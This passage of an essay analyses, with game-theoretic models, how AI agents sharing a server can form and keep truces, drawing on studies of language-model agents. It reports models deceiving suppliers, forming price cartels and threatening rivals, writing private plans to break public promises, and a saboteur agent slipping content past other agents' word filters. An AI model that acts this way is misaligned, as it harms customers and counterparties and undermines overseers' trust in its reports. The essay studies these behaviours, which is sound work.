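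Training appears to have affected how common such behaviour is. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced the lies, cartels and threats against rivals to two kinds of training, one for running a business and one for resisting hostile agents. He adds that the behaviours disappeared when the company left this training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the deception was gone but that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than its predecessors. The good disposition is hard to separate from the bad one, since training an agent to stand up to exploitation ought to make it better at defending a truce, but here it seems to have made the agent threaten competitors as well.

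The improvement did not carry over to every later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. These models differ in many ways besides the training that Anthropic removed, so comparing them does not show which difference caused the change in behavior. Tran and Yu's experiments are better evidence that the training partner matters, because they changed little else, but they used far smaller models.

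Claude Opus 5 joined price truces and then broke them. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 across all runs, compared with two for a GPT model and one for a Kimi model. These counts can't be converted into rates without knowing how many truces each model joined. Customers would also have gained from some of the breaches, since a broken cartel means lower prices. Opus 5 noted at one point that fixing prices might violate American competition law, but it later moved towards similar schemes. It could evidently recognise a harmful truce, but it still proposed truces and broke some of those it had proposed.

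General measures of good behaviour did not predict this. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit, ahead of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. An audit that mostly covers how a model treats its users may not show how it treats a competitor after a deal.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of these three newer models colluded, but all of them deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Opus 5.5 misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. An agent that deceives a supplier could also deceive another agent after a truce.

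## What if neither side can tell what the other intends?

Agent A can know the value of a truce without knowing whether agent B is sincere or an opportunist that will attack when it sees an advantage. A therefore has to decide how much trust in B is enough to keep the truce.

### How much trust holding requires

Let p be the probability A assigns to B being sincere. Suppose an opportunist would strike in the first round, and any strike leads to permanent fighting. At a δ of 0.9, permanent fighting from the second round on is worth 9. A's totals are then as follows.

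| | B is sincere | B is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| **A strikes** | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 9 = 10 |

By holding, A gains 16 if B is sincere and loses 1 if it isn't. Holding therefore pays when

16p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/17, which is about 0.06.

When δ is high, A can be almost sure that B is an opportunist and still do better to hold, because finding out takes only one bad round. At a δ of 0.6, the future matters less. Against a sincere B, holding is worth 7.5 and striking 6.5, so A gains only 1 by holding, and it still loses 1 by holding against an opportunist. A therefore needs the probability that B is sincere, p, to be at least 0.5 for holding to be worthwhile. For any δ from 0.5 up, the lowest such p is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

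A needs more confidence in B before holding if B can lock A out. Suppose A gets 0 in every round after B strikes it first, but A can't do the same to B. If both strike at once, they fight as before. At a δ of 0.9, holding against an opportunist is now worth 0 to A and striking is still worth 10, so A loses 10 by holding instead of 1. Holding therefore makes sense for A only if 16p ≥ 10(1 − p), which requires a p of at least 10/26, or about 0.38.

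| δ | Lowest p if a strike leads to fighting | Lowest p if B's first strike locks A out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

Patience helps much less in the last column. The formula there is 1/(4δ − 1), which never falls below a third, because a patient agent also has more to lose from a lockout. This fits Jervis's argument in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states are suspicious mainly because they fear being exploited, and that a state able to survive a surprise attack can wait and see what the other does. An operator who keeps backups of A's work and protects its account makes it less risky for A to trust B, even if nobody learns anything new about B.

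### What a quiet spell proves

If opportunists always struck in the first round, one quiet round would prove B sincere. Suppose instead that an opportunist strikes in one round in five, and that A starts with a p of 0.3. A sincere B stays quiet for ten rounds with certainty, and an opportunist does so with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, A's new p is

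0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107) ≈ 0.8.

The table shows how much this depends on the kind of opportunist A has in mind.

| Quiet rounds | Opportunist strikes 1 round in 5 | Opportunist strikes 1 round in 50 | Opportunist waits for the best moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

In the last column, both kinds of agent behave identically until the opportunist gets the opening it is waiting for, so A learns nothing from the wait. A also learns nothing from rounds in which B had nothing to gain. If the job queue was full in only three of the ten rounds, and B had no reason to cancel anything in the other seven, p rises only from 0.3 to about 0.46, even against the opportunist in the first column.

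Trust also falls faster than it rises. Suppose A's logs wrongly record a strike by a sincere B once in a hundred rounds. If p is 0.8, a single apparent strike lowers it to about 0.17, and A then needs about 14 quiet rounds to return it to 0.8.

A should sometimes hold even when p is low. At a δ of 0.9, against an opportunist that strikes one round in five, holding until B strikes is worth 15 to A and striking first is worth 13.2. A therefore does better to hold even if it is certain that B is this kind of opportunist. A needs more trust in B for decisions that expose it further, such as letting B change A's files.

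### How two sincere agents can come to blows

B also doubts A's sincerity. Suppose δ is 0.6 and both agents are sincere, but each thinks there is only a 45 per cent chance that the other is. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so both strike, and each takes the other's strike as proof that its doubts were justified.

Thomas Schelling analysed this kind of trap in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), where he asked whether small fears could grow as each side took account of the other's. His example was a householder who goes downstairs with a gun at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

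Schelling's first answer was that two sides' fear of each other need not make them more likely to attack. In his example, each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack and −0.5 from suffering one, and both get 0 if they attack together. Each side also has some chance of attacking for no good reason, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20 per cent for each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither attacks on purpose and the risk of war stays at its original level. The same is true whenever both chances are below 50 per cent. If one side's chance rises above that, the other does better to attack, and the first side, knowing this, attacks too, so war is certain.

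Fear multiplies when it makes accidents more likely. Schelling imagined two countries with imperfect warning systems. A country that grows more worried sets its system to react to weaker evidence. This catches more real attacks but also causes more false alarms, each of which triggers an attack on the other country. The other country then has more to fear and adjusts its system in the same way.

The same could happen with the scripts that agents leave running. Suppose each agent starts with a 2 per cent chance per round of striking by accident, then makes its script more sensitive, adding half a percentage point for every point of the other's chance. The two chances settle at 4 per cent, since 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. If each adds 0.9 of a point instead, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds a full point or more, they keep climbing. Both agents would be safer with less sensitive scripts, but Schelling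 saw that an agreement on this would be hard to enforce, because the setting is a rule about future decisions that the other side may be unable to see.

He also concluded that a country can be safer if it visibly gives up its ability to surprise the other side, or pays for the other side's warning system, because an opponent that feels secure has less reason to attack.

Jervis used the term security dilemma for a related problem, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but criminals. But a British navy big enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut off other countries' trade. Agents on a server can protect themselves in both ways. Backups threaten nobody, but if A acquires the right to suspend accounts so that it can stop an attack, B becomes less safe, whatever A intends.

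According to Jervis, states that don't realize their own weapons alarm others conclude that anyone who objects to these, in their view harmless, weapons must be planning an attack. He also warned against overcorrecting. British leaders had learned from the First World War that fear can produce conflict, and they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. An AI agent that attributes every strike to fear would be just as easy to exploit.

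### When good intentions are not enough

A truce could still fail even if each side knew the other's motives perfectly. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a settlement would nearly always leave both better off. One reason he gave is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep the settlement, even if neither hides anything.

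Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Both know this, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to shoot. He adds that repeated interaction doesn't solve the problem, however long they expect to live side by side, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Two agents that can each lock the other out with certainty are in the same position, and even a p of 1 would not make a self-interested agent hold.

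Under Fearon's condition for such a trap, peace is impossible when the advantage of striking first exceeds the total damage a war would do to both sides. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, and whichever attacks first wins with a probability of 0.7. The advantage of striking first is then 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. If a war does 0.1 worth of damage to each state, an attack is worth 0.6 to either. Each must therefore get at least 0.6 of the territory to stay peaceful, which is impossible. If the damage to each is 0.25, an attack is worth only 0.45, and any split that gives both at least that much can last.

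A future change in power can cause similar trouble. Powell (2006) argues that surprise attacks of this kind share a basic mechanism with preventive wars, in which a state attacks before its rival grows stronger. If B will receive administrator rights next week, it may sincerely promise today not to use them against A, but A has to consider what B will want once it has them.

The remedy depends on why the agents are fighting. If both want peace and fight only because they expect to be attacked, better information about each other could be enough to stop them. If they want to fight, they will do so even with full information, and someone has to take away their means of attack or make them lose more by fighting.

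### How doubt can support a truce

Uncertainty can also help a truce. If A and B know exactly how many rounds they will play and each knows the other is self-interested, they fight from the start. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that doubt about what the other player is like can make cooperation rational.

A simple version of the argument uses the base game. Suppose A and B will meet exactly 200 times and count all rounds equally. A is self-interested and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is sincere. Any strike leads to fighting until the end. With m rounds left, the most A can get by striking is 5 + (m − 1). If A holds until B strikes, it gets 3m from a sincere B and at least m − 1 from an opportunist, even one that strikes immediately. Holding is the better choice when

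3mp + (m − 1)(1 − p) ≥ m + 4, or p ≥ 5/(2m + 1).

With p at 0.05, this is true as long as at least 50 rounds remain. An opportunist can work this out too. If A is sure to hold in the next round, B gets 3 + 5 by waiting one round before it strikes, instead of 5 + 1 by striking now. So B pretends to be sincere, and the two agents keep the peace for at least the first 150 rounds. In a game of 2,000 rounds, they would keep it for at least 1,950.

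A learns nothing from those 150 quiet rounds, because the opportunist was imitating a sincere agent throughout. The truce is still real, and A earns far more from it than from fighting. A only has to remember that the truce will stop protecting it as the end approaches. Andreoni and Miller tested this theory directly in an experiment with people, reported in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and found that it appeared to predict the participants' behaviour well.

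Developers could help by making a few agents reliably sincere, since opportunists would then have reason to imitate them. This works only if other agents cannot tell the sincere agents from the opportunists. An agent that could identify an opportunist would have no reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### Starting with small stakes

A can also limit what it loses if its trust is misplaced, by starting with little at stake. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other, set the stakes of their relationship together, and decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. It shows that an equilibrium in which they start small is the only one that survives a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate.

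On the server, A and B might first agree to leave alone only jobs shorter than ten minutes. If the first round is worth a tenth of a normal one, A loses 0.1 instead of 1 by trusting an opportunist that strikes immediately. With δ at 0.9, the lowest p at which holding is worthwhile then falls from about 0.06 to below 0.01.

The plan can fail because an opportunist may ignore a small prize and wait for a larger one. Whether it does depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose an opportunist's task is nearly over, so that its own δ is only 0.25, and that any strike ends the dealings for good. If it strikes now, it gets 5. If the stakes double each round, it can hold now for 3 and strike next round for 10, which is worth 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5 now, so it waits. If the stakes grow by half each round, waiting is worth only 3 + 0.25 × 7.5 = 4.875, so it strikes while little is at risk. In this example,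 the stakes must grow by less than 60 per cent a round to expose the opportunist early.

Small stakes also do not protect an agent from a lockout. If B needs full administrator rights even for the smallest shared task, A risks being locked out completely in the first round.

### Why a misreading starts a conflict and how the conflict ends

Fear explains how sincere agents begin to fight. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) models how fighting between hostile groups of people can end without a peacemaker, a treaty or any change in either side's character, even though each new strike confirms the fear and so seems to imply that they will never stop.

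Two groups take turns, with a new member acting each time, as if two teams shared a server and each sent a fresh agent every session. Each agent first responds to the one before it and then acts towards the one after it. It sees only whether the last agent seems to have struck, not the history of the quarrel. It sometimes mistakes restraint for a strike, but it always recognizes a real strike. The other group also has a small chance of being hostile, in which case it always strikes.

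Suppose the first agent holds back and the second mistakes this for a strike. The second agent now thinks the other group is probably hostile, so it strikes. The third agent sees a real strike and draws the same conclusion about the second agent's group. Neither group is hostile, but each new agent has good reason to think the other group is.

As time passes, an apparent strike becomes weaker evidence. After one turn, only one misreading could have caused it. After 50 turns, a misreading at any of them could have started a chain of retaliation that is still going. If μ₀ is the original probability that the other group is hostile and π the chance of a misreading, the probability of hostility after an apparent strike at turn t is

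μₜ = μ₀ / [μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)].

This probability falls as t grows and approaches μ₀, the level at which the groups were initially willing to cooperate. At some turn it drops far enough for an agent to risk holding, even though it has just seen a strike. If the other group isn't hostile, peace returns and lasts until the next misreading.

The model requires a game in which agents want to match each other, so suppose a lone striker gets 2 instead of 5, with the other payoffs unchanged. Suppose also that μ₀ is 0.1 and that one hold in a hundred looks like a strike. An agent should then risk holding if the probability of hostility is below about 0.663. After an apparent strike, that probability is 0.917 at the first turn and still 0.694 at the fifth. At the sixth it is 0.655, so the sixth agent holds whatever it has seen, and the cycle begins again. If μ₀ is 0.2, no agent holds regardless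 of what it has seen until turn 14.

Fewer misreadings hardly help in this model. If only one hold in a thousand looks like a strike, an apparent strike is much stronger evidence of hostility, so agents wait until turn 58 before risking a hold. Conflicts start a tenth as often but last far longer. Between two groups that aren't hostile, agents see an apparent strike about 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent when misreadings are more common. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the losses don't vanish even as misreadings become arbitrarily rare, unless the original suspicion vanishes too. Conflicts also last longer when fighting is less painful, when peace is worth less, or when an agent that holds alone suffers more.

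The regular timing depends on agents knowing which turn it is; if they don't, they restart cooperation at random times. The cycles also persist if agents can see a fixed number of past acts. But some forgetting is essential, because an agent that could trace the quarrel back to a misreading of its own side's action would know that the fighting was no evidence of the other group's intentions, and would try to end it immediately. AI agents could be at either extreme, since some can read a server's complete logs and others start each session with no memory of the last.

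The result applies only to agents that strike out of fear and would rather share the queue than take all of it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if each encounter were a prisoner's dilemma, their players would always strike, because each acts only once and has no future payoffs to protect. The model also assumes that agents apply Bayes' rule correctly. The agents that ended Anthropic's turf war did conclude that their rivals weren't hostile, but they did so by working out that their instructions conflicted, which is quicker than waiting for the evidence to become uninformative.

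### What language models did when they could not tell

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* put language models in roughly the position of the two gunslingers, because any attack ended the game. The study tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and each model played only against copies of itself. There were four versions of the game, with 80 games of each. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, but the agents knew about this limit in only one version.

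| Version | Games with an attack | Attacks in round one | Games peaceful after round one | Of those, attacked later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, length unknown | 52 (65%) | 51 | 29 | 1 |
| Three agents | 65 (81.3%) | 59 | 21 | 6 |
| Two agents, ten rounds known | 80 (100%) | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Two agents with public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 47 | 1 |

The last two columns show how well a quiet first round predicted lasting peace. When two agents didn't know the length of the game, 28 of the 29 games that began quietly stayed peaceful. Sonnet, which never attacked in this version, played 20 of them, but eight of the other nine also stayed peaceful. When the agents knew that there were exactly ten rounds, every game that began quietly still ended in an attack, because opportunists waited instead of striking at once.

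The agents that attacked in the first version were often right to expect an attack, since GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini together attacked in roughly 65 per cent of their first moves. But attacking was probably still a mistake if the payoffs resembled those of the base game. If δ is 0.9 and neither agent gains anything after an attack ends the game, holding is worth 30 against an agent that holds and 0 against one that attacks, while attacking is worth 5 and 1 respectively. Holding is therefore the better choice if the chance that the other agent holds is above 1 in 26, or about 0.04, and roughly a third of first moves were peaceful.

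The agents couldn't do this calculation, because the study gave them only a ranking of the outcomes, without numbers. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* quotes GPT-5 as calling attack the "maximin, risk-dominant choice". A maximin player picks the option whose worst result is least bad, whether the other agent is 1 per cent or 99 per cent likely to be sincere. An agent that reasons like this would ignore evidence of good intentions and respond only to a change in what an attack could do to it.

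Across all four versions, GPT-5's games ended in an attack 96.3 per cent of the time, Gemini's 85 per cent, GPT-5 Mini's 75 per cent and Sonnet's 32.5 per cent. So, at least in this game, an agent that knew which model it faced would have had a much better starting estimate of p than one that didn't. These models are now well behind the strongest ones, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

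### An innocent agent condemned

Agents can also make mistakes when they have plenty of evidence. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a role-playing game built by 12 agents in the AI Village, a public project in which AI models from several companies each have a computer and share a group chat. The organisers had every agent roll a die each morning, and any that rolled a 1 secretly became a saboteur for the day and had to slip references to eggs into the game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote a suspect out until the next morning.

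On the first day, technical problems made GPT-5 unusually quiet, and the others grew suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 was so convinced of GPT-5's guilt that it claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in a script GPT-5 had written. Every other agent went along with this, and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur.

The die gave each agent a one-in-six chance of being a saboteur. A pattern in the blank spaces should have raised that probability only if saboteurs' scripts were more likely than innocent ones to contain it. Someone who searches hard enough can find a pattern in almost any script, so finding one was very weak evidence, and the probability should have stayed close to one in six. The unanimous vote added little because the other agents were endorsing DeepSeek's finding rather than making their own.

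This is a single episode, and the organisers had told the agents to expect saboteurs, which agents on an ordinary server have less reason to expect. But the confusion behind it is common. Tekofsky reports that the weaker models' blunders often looked like deliberate sabotage to the more capable ones. Claude Opus 4.6, which was a saboteur, got an egg into the game undetected by drawing its shape, which the other agents' word filters could not catch. An agent that looks for proof of bad faith will tend to suspect clumsy partners and overlook skilful saboteurs. DeepSeek could have checked its method by running the same search on one of its own scripts.

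## Can messages, apologies and costly gestures make a truce credible?

An agent that doubts another's intentions can ask about them, but an opportunist will give the same reassuring answer as a sincere agent. Some answers can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that sending a message doesn't itself affect the speaker's payoff, but the listener's response can help or hurt the speaker, and sometimes a liar would lose by being believed.

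### When a promise carries information

Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement about what the speaker will do. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to follow through. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when the statement is true. Suppose A and B each need one of two identical servers tonight, and A writes that it will use the first. If B believes this and takes the second, A does best to keep its word. If A secretly planned to use the second, the lie would send B there too and slow both jobs. The message passes both tests, so B can rely on it.

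"I will stop if you stop" fails both tests in a single round of the base game. If B believes A and holds, A earns 5 by striking and only 3 by keeping its word. A also wants B to hold whether A plans to hold or strike. Farrell and Rabin conclude that talking cannot get two self-interested players to cooperate in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

In the repeated game, B can read the message as an offer to hold until the other side strikes and to fight from then on. At a δ of 0.9, A earns 30 by keeping this promise and 14 by breaking it at once, so the offer is self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because an A that plans to strike immediately still gains from being believed. It gets 14 if B believes the offer and 10 if B goes on fighting. Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion about two firms that promise each other to restrict their output.

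They add that such an offer could pass the second test if the punishment left a promise-breaker sufficiently worse off than if it had never made peace. B cannot punish A that harshly in the base game, because A can always earn at least 1 a round by striking. An operator could do so by removing any agent that broke a written promise, but the truce would then have an enforcer. A promise-breaker would earn 5 in total instead of the 10 it would get from open fighting.

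The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that players learn nothing about each other's moves from an agreement that fails the second test. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly with a stag hunt. In this game, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and worst if the other doesn't. The repeated base game has the same structure when δ is high. One player in each pair sent a written message about what he or she intended to do.

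| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises kept | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Aumann's argument was too pessimistic about these people. Most kept a promise when they had some reason to keep it, even though a liar would also have wanted the other player to believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma they met a random partner each time, so they had no such reason, and they broke nine promises in ten. A promise to stop striking therefore deserves more trust when the agent making it expects to stay on the same server for a long time. People's promises were also much less reliable when they had made their choice before writing (third row), which suggests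 further caution.

### Steadier play between small models

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) used the same payoffs as the base game. It paired copies of four small open models, Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, for ten rounds, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be. In half the games, each agent wrote one sentence to the other before both chose. With messages, the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose from 42 to 72 per cent, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74 a round.

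Some of this improvement had little to do with trust. Messages also seem to have reduced a habit of switching between cooperating and defecting. Without messages, 80 per cent of the Qwen agents and 86 per cent of the Granite agents switched at every opportunity. They did much the same in a game where cooperating was always the better choice, often switching in step with each other, which two tit-for-tat players would never do. Across all four games, messages reduced switching from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent of opportunities.

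To test whether the messages' content mattered, the researchers replayed some of the decisions with different text. A real message from the partner lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and irrelevant remarks about the colour of the sky and grass lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message. But when they presented the same irrelevant text as a message from the partner, all four models became less steady than with no message at all.

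The effect of a message on the models also depended on what the partner had just done. Gemma played less steadily when the message conflicted with the partner's last move, as when a selfish message followed cooperation or a friendly one followed defection. An agent that writes "let us stop" just after striking may therefore gain less from the message than one that holds fire first and then writes.

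### Promises that agents planned to break

Agents can cooperate more after a message even if some of them don't do what they announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, measured how often GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 broke their announcements. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group and then chose what to do. For each model, the table gives one game in which it often broke its announcements and one in which it rarely did. In these results, all five agents ran the same model.

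| Model | Often broken | Rarely broken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7%, splitting a restaurant bill | 15.3%, a joint effort limited by its weakest member |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.6%, going to a bar that is only fun if uncrowded | 10.2%, fishing in a shared lake |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.9%, waiting for one agent to pay a cost for all | 0%, a joint effort limited by its weakest member |

These results fit the second of Farrell and Rabin's tests. In the joint-effort game, an agent that plans to do little gains nothing by persuading the others to work hard, because the least effort sets everyone's reward. When the agents split a bill, one that plans to order the expensive dish gains if the others believe it will order the cheap one and order that themselves. In this game, a five-player prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5.2's announcements were almost always false. Where the models broke the most announcements,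 more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in their private plans.

A false announcement can still be informative. Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then nearly always ordered the cheap one, which gave each of them close to the best shared payoff. In a game with two choices, a listener who knows that announcements are wrong 98 per cent of the time can reverse them and predict the action with 98 per cent accuracy, but an agent from another developer probably won't know to do this.

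Honesty does not guarantee peace either, since agents on a server could cancel each other's jobs and always announce it accurately beforehand. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents to split the bill, about nine in ten announcements were false in the first round. By the fourth round, all the agents were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoffs stayed at the level of mutual defection.

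An agent that trusts promises can do very badly among agents that break them. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, the Llama agent ordered it, but they ordered the expensive one. Letting the Llama agent speak last, after hearing every announcement, lowered its payoff to −0.10. The gap did not close in ten rounds, even though the agents saw every broken promise.

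Shi and colleagues told the agents to maximise their own outcome and asked them to plan before making an announcement. People in Charness's experiment kept fewer promises when they chose what to do before making them, so agents might be more honest if they spoke before planning. Each model became more honest over time in some games. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the bill game, but only 6 per cent in the second and 12 to 28 per cent in later rounds.

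### Agreements that fail without a lie

Two agents can also agree honestly and still damage each other's work. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two coding agents separate requests from different developers. In the tasks they call contradictory, both requests affected the same code, and the obvious ways to meet them conflicted. A design that satisfied both developers always existed, so neither agent could gain by deceiving the other. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both developers.

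| Arrangement | Both requests met |
|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% |
| Two agents, aware but unable to communicate | 26% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20–32% |
| The same, with each also shown the other's request | 56% |
| Two agents working one after the other | 54% |

The agents usually discussed the right piece of code, and in 59 per cent of the conversations about contradictory tasks they reached a concrete agreement. But recipients left about a third of all messages unread, and read only 21 to 23 per cent before making their first edit. If each message has a two-thirds chance of being read, an offer and its acceptance are both read only about 44 per cent of the time. An agent whose offer goes unread may conclude that the other has rejected it.

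Even after agreeing on a sound design, some pairs failed because each agent left the final merging to the other, or because both avoided the disputed code. Among agents that knew each other's requests, pairs that named an owner for the disputed code succeeded in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 29 per cent for the rest. A truce with specific terms, such as "I use the queue until noon and you use it afterwards", may therefore be easier to keep than a general promise not to interfere.

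Knowing who had made each edit sometimes led agents to overwrite each other's work more often. When agents worked in turn, those that could see the edit history overwrote the other's work in 30 per cent of hand-offs, compared with 15 per cent for those that saw only the current code. Transcripts suggest that when agents saw another agent's name on an edit, they often assumed the edit was a mistaken attempt at their own task.

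### What makes a gesture convincing

When words are not enough, A can do something that an opportunist would not find worthwhile. Farrell and Rabin mention the standard example of a worker who proves her ability by getting an education that a less able worker would not bother with. The gesture separates sincere agents from opportunists if a sincere agent gains more by being believed than it gives up to make the gesture, and an opportunist would gain less than it gives up.

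Suppose B will go on fighting unless A convinces it that A will keep a truce. At a δ of 0.9, a sincere A earns 30 from a truce and 10 from fighting, so it gains 20 if B believes it. An opportunist whose task is nearly over would use B's trust to strike once, earning 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4. B can therefore tell the two apart if A makes a sacrifice worth more than 4 and less than 20, since only a sincere A would still come out ahead. For example, A could delete some of its unfinished jobs, worth 10 in total.

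This kind of sacrifice does not work against an opportunist with a more ambitious plan. Suppose B would stop guarding its account during a truce, and A could then lock B out for good. A would earn 5 in every round, or 50 in total. An opportunist would therefore gain 40 by being believed, so it would sacrifice more to win B's trust than a sincere agent would.

A's right to revoke accounts makes deception profitable, so A can solve this by giving up that right and keeping only the right to cancel jobs. Suppose this lowers A's payoff by 2, because it must now ask an administrator to remove old accounts.

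| A's total at a δ of 0.9 | Sincere A | A that would lock B out |
|---|---|---|
| The fighting continues | 10 | 10 |
| B believes A's words | 30 | 50 |
| B believes A after A sacrifices 15 | 15 | 35 |
| B believes A after A gives up the lockout | 28 | 28 at most |

In the third row, both types do better by making the sacrifice than by fighting, so both would make it and B would learn nothing from it. In the last row, the former opportunist earns 28 by keeping the truce and would earn only 12 by cancelling B's jobs, so B no longer needs to know which type it faces.

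A should not give up all its power to strike. If it could not even cancel a job, a self-interested B would take the whole queue in every round and A would earn nothing. A must also be unable to take back any right it gives up. An agent with root access can restore its own permissions, so the surrender is credible only if an administrator, or an account that A doesn't control, holds the right from then on.

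### Small risks taken one at a time

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to reduce tension without first trusting each other. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites a response. It keeps enough weapons to retaliate and answers any attack in proportion. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession is larger. President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states did. A treaty followed in August, but the two governments had been negotiating about tests for years, so the announcement may have been only part of the cause.

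In the base game, the first side to hold should keep holding briefly even if the other side doesn't reciprocate at once. Suppose A and B are fighting and B plays tit-for-tat. If A holds for one round and then strikes again, B copies the hold just as A strikes, and the two then take turns striking. If A holds for two rounds, B also holds in the second and the truce begins. At a δ of 0.9, this raises A's total from 10 to 27. If B always strikes, the two rounds of holding lower A's total by 1.9. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance that B will reciprocate is above about 10 per cent.

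The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled how such concessions can build trust between states. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is sincere, and that a concession gains A nothing and costs it x if B is not. With the gains from the earlier example, a sincere A will make the concession if

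0.4 × 20 ≥ 0.6x, or x ≤ 13.3.

An opportunist expects to gain only 4 from B's trust, so it will not risk more than about 2.7. A concession that puts 5 at risk would show that A is sincere. If the chance that B is sincere is only 10 per cent, the range of useful concessions falls to between 0.4 and 2.2. When distrust is deep, the first concession should be smaller, because a sincere agent would not risk a large one.

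*Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) reports laboratory experiments that strongly support the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts. This makes it more plausible that people read risk as a sign of good faith, but AI agents may not. GPT-5, which chose its moves by comparing their worst possible outcomes, would refuse to risk even a small concession, however likely B was to return it.

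### What an apology has to cost

A gesture can also repair a truce after a breach. In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) simulated populations of 100 players who could agree to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but sometimes defected by mistake. In one version, a player who broke the agreement owed the victim 4 units, and the agreement ended. In another, the player could keep the agreement going by apologising, which meant paying the victim a different amount. Successful strategies spread as players imitated one another.

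In the simulation, cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2. If an apology costs 0.5, a player who defects and apologises in every round receives 2, pays 0.5 and keeps 1.5, whereas an honest player keeps only 1. Such players took over the population, and there was less cooperation than when nobody could apologise. If an apology costs 1.5, a player who defects and apologises keeps only 0.5. Apologies worked best when they cost more than cooperating and less than the penalty for ending the agreement. When apologies were very expensive, players did better by ending the agreement and taking revenge.

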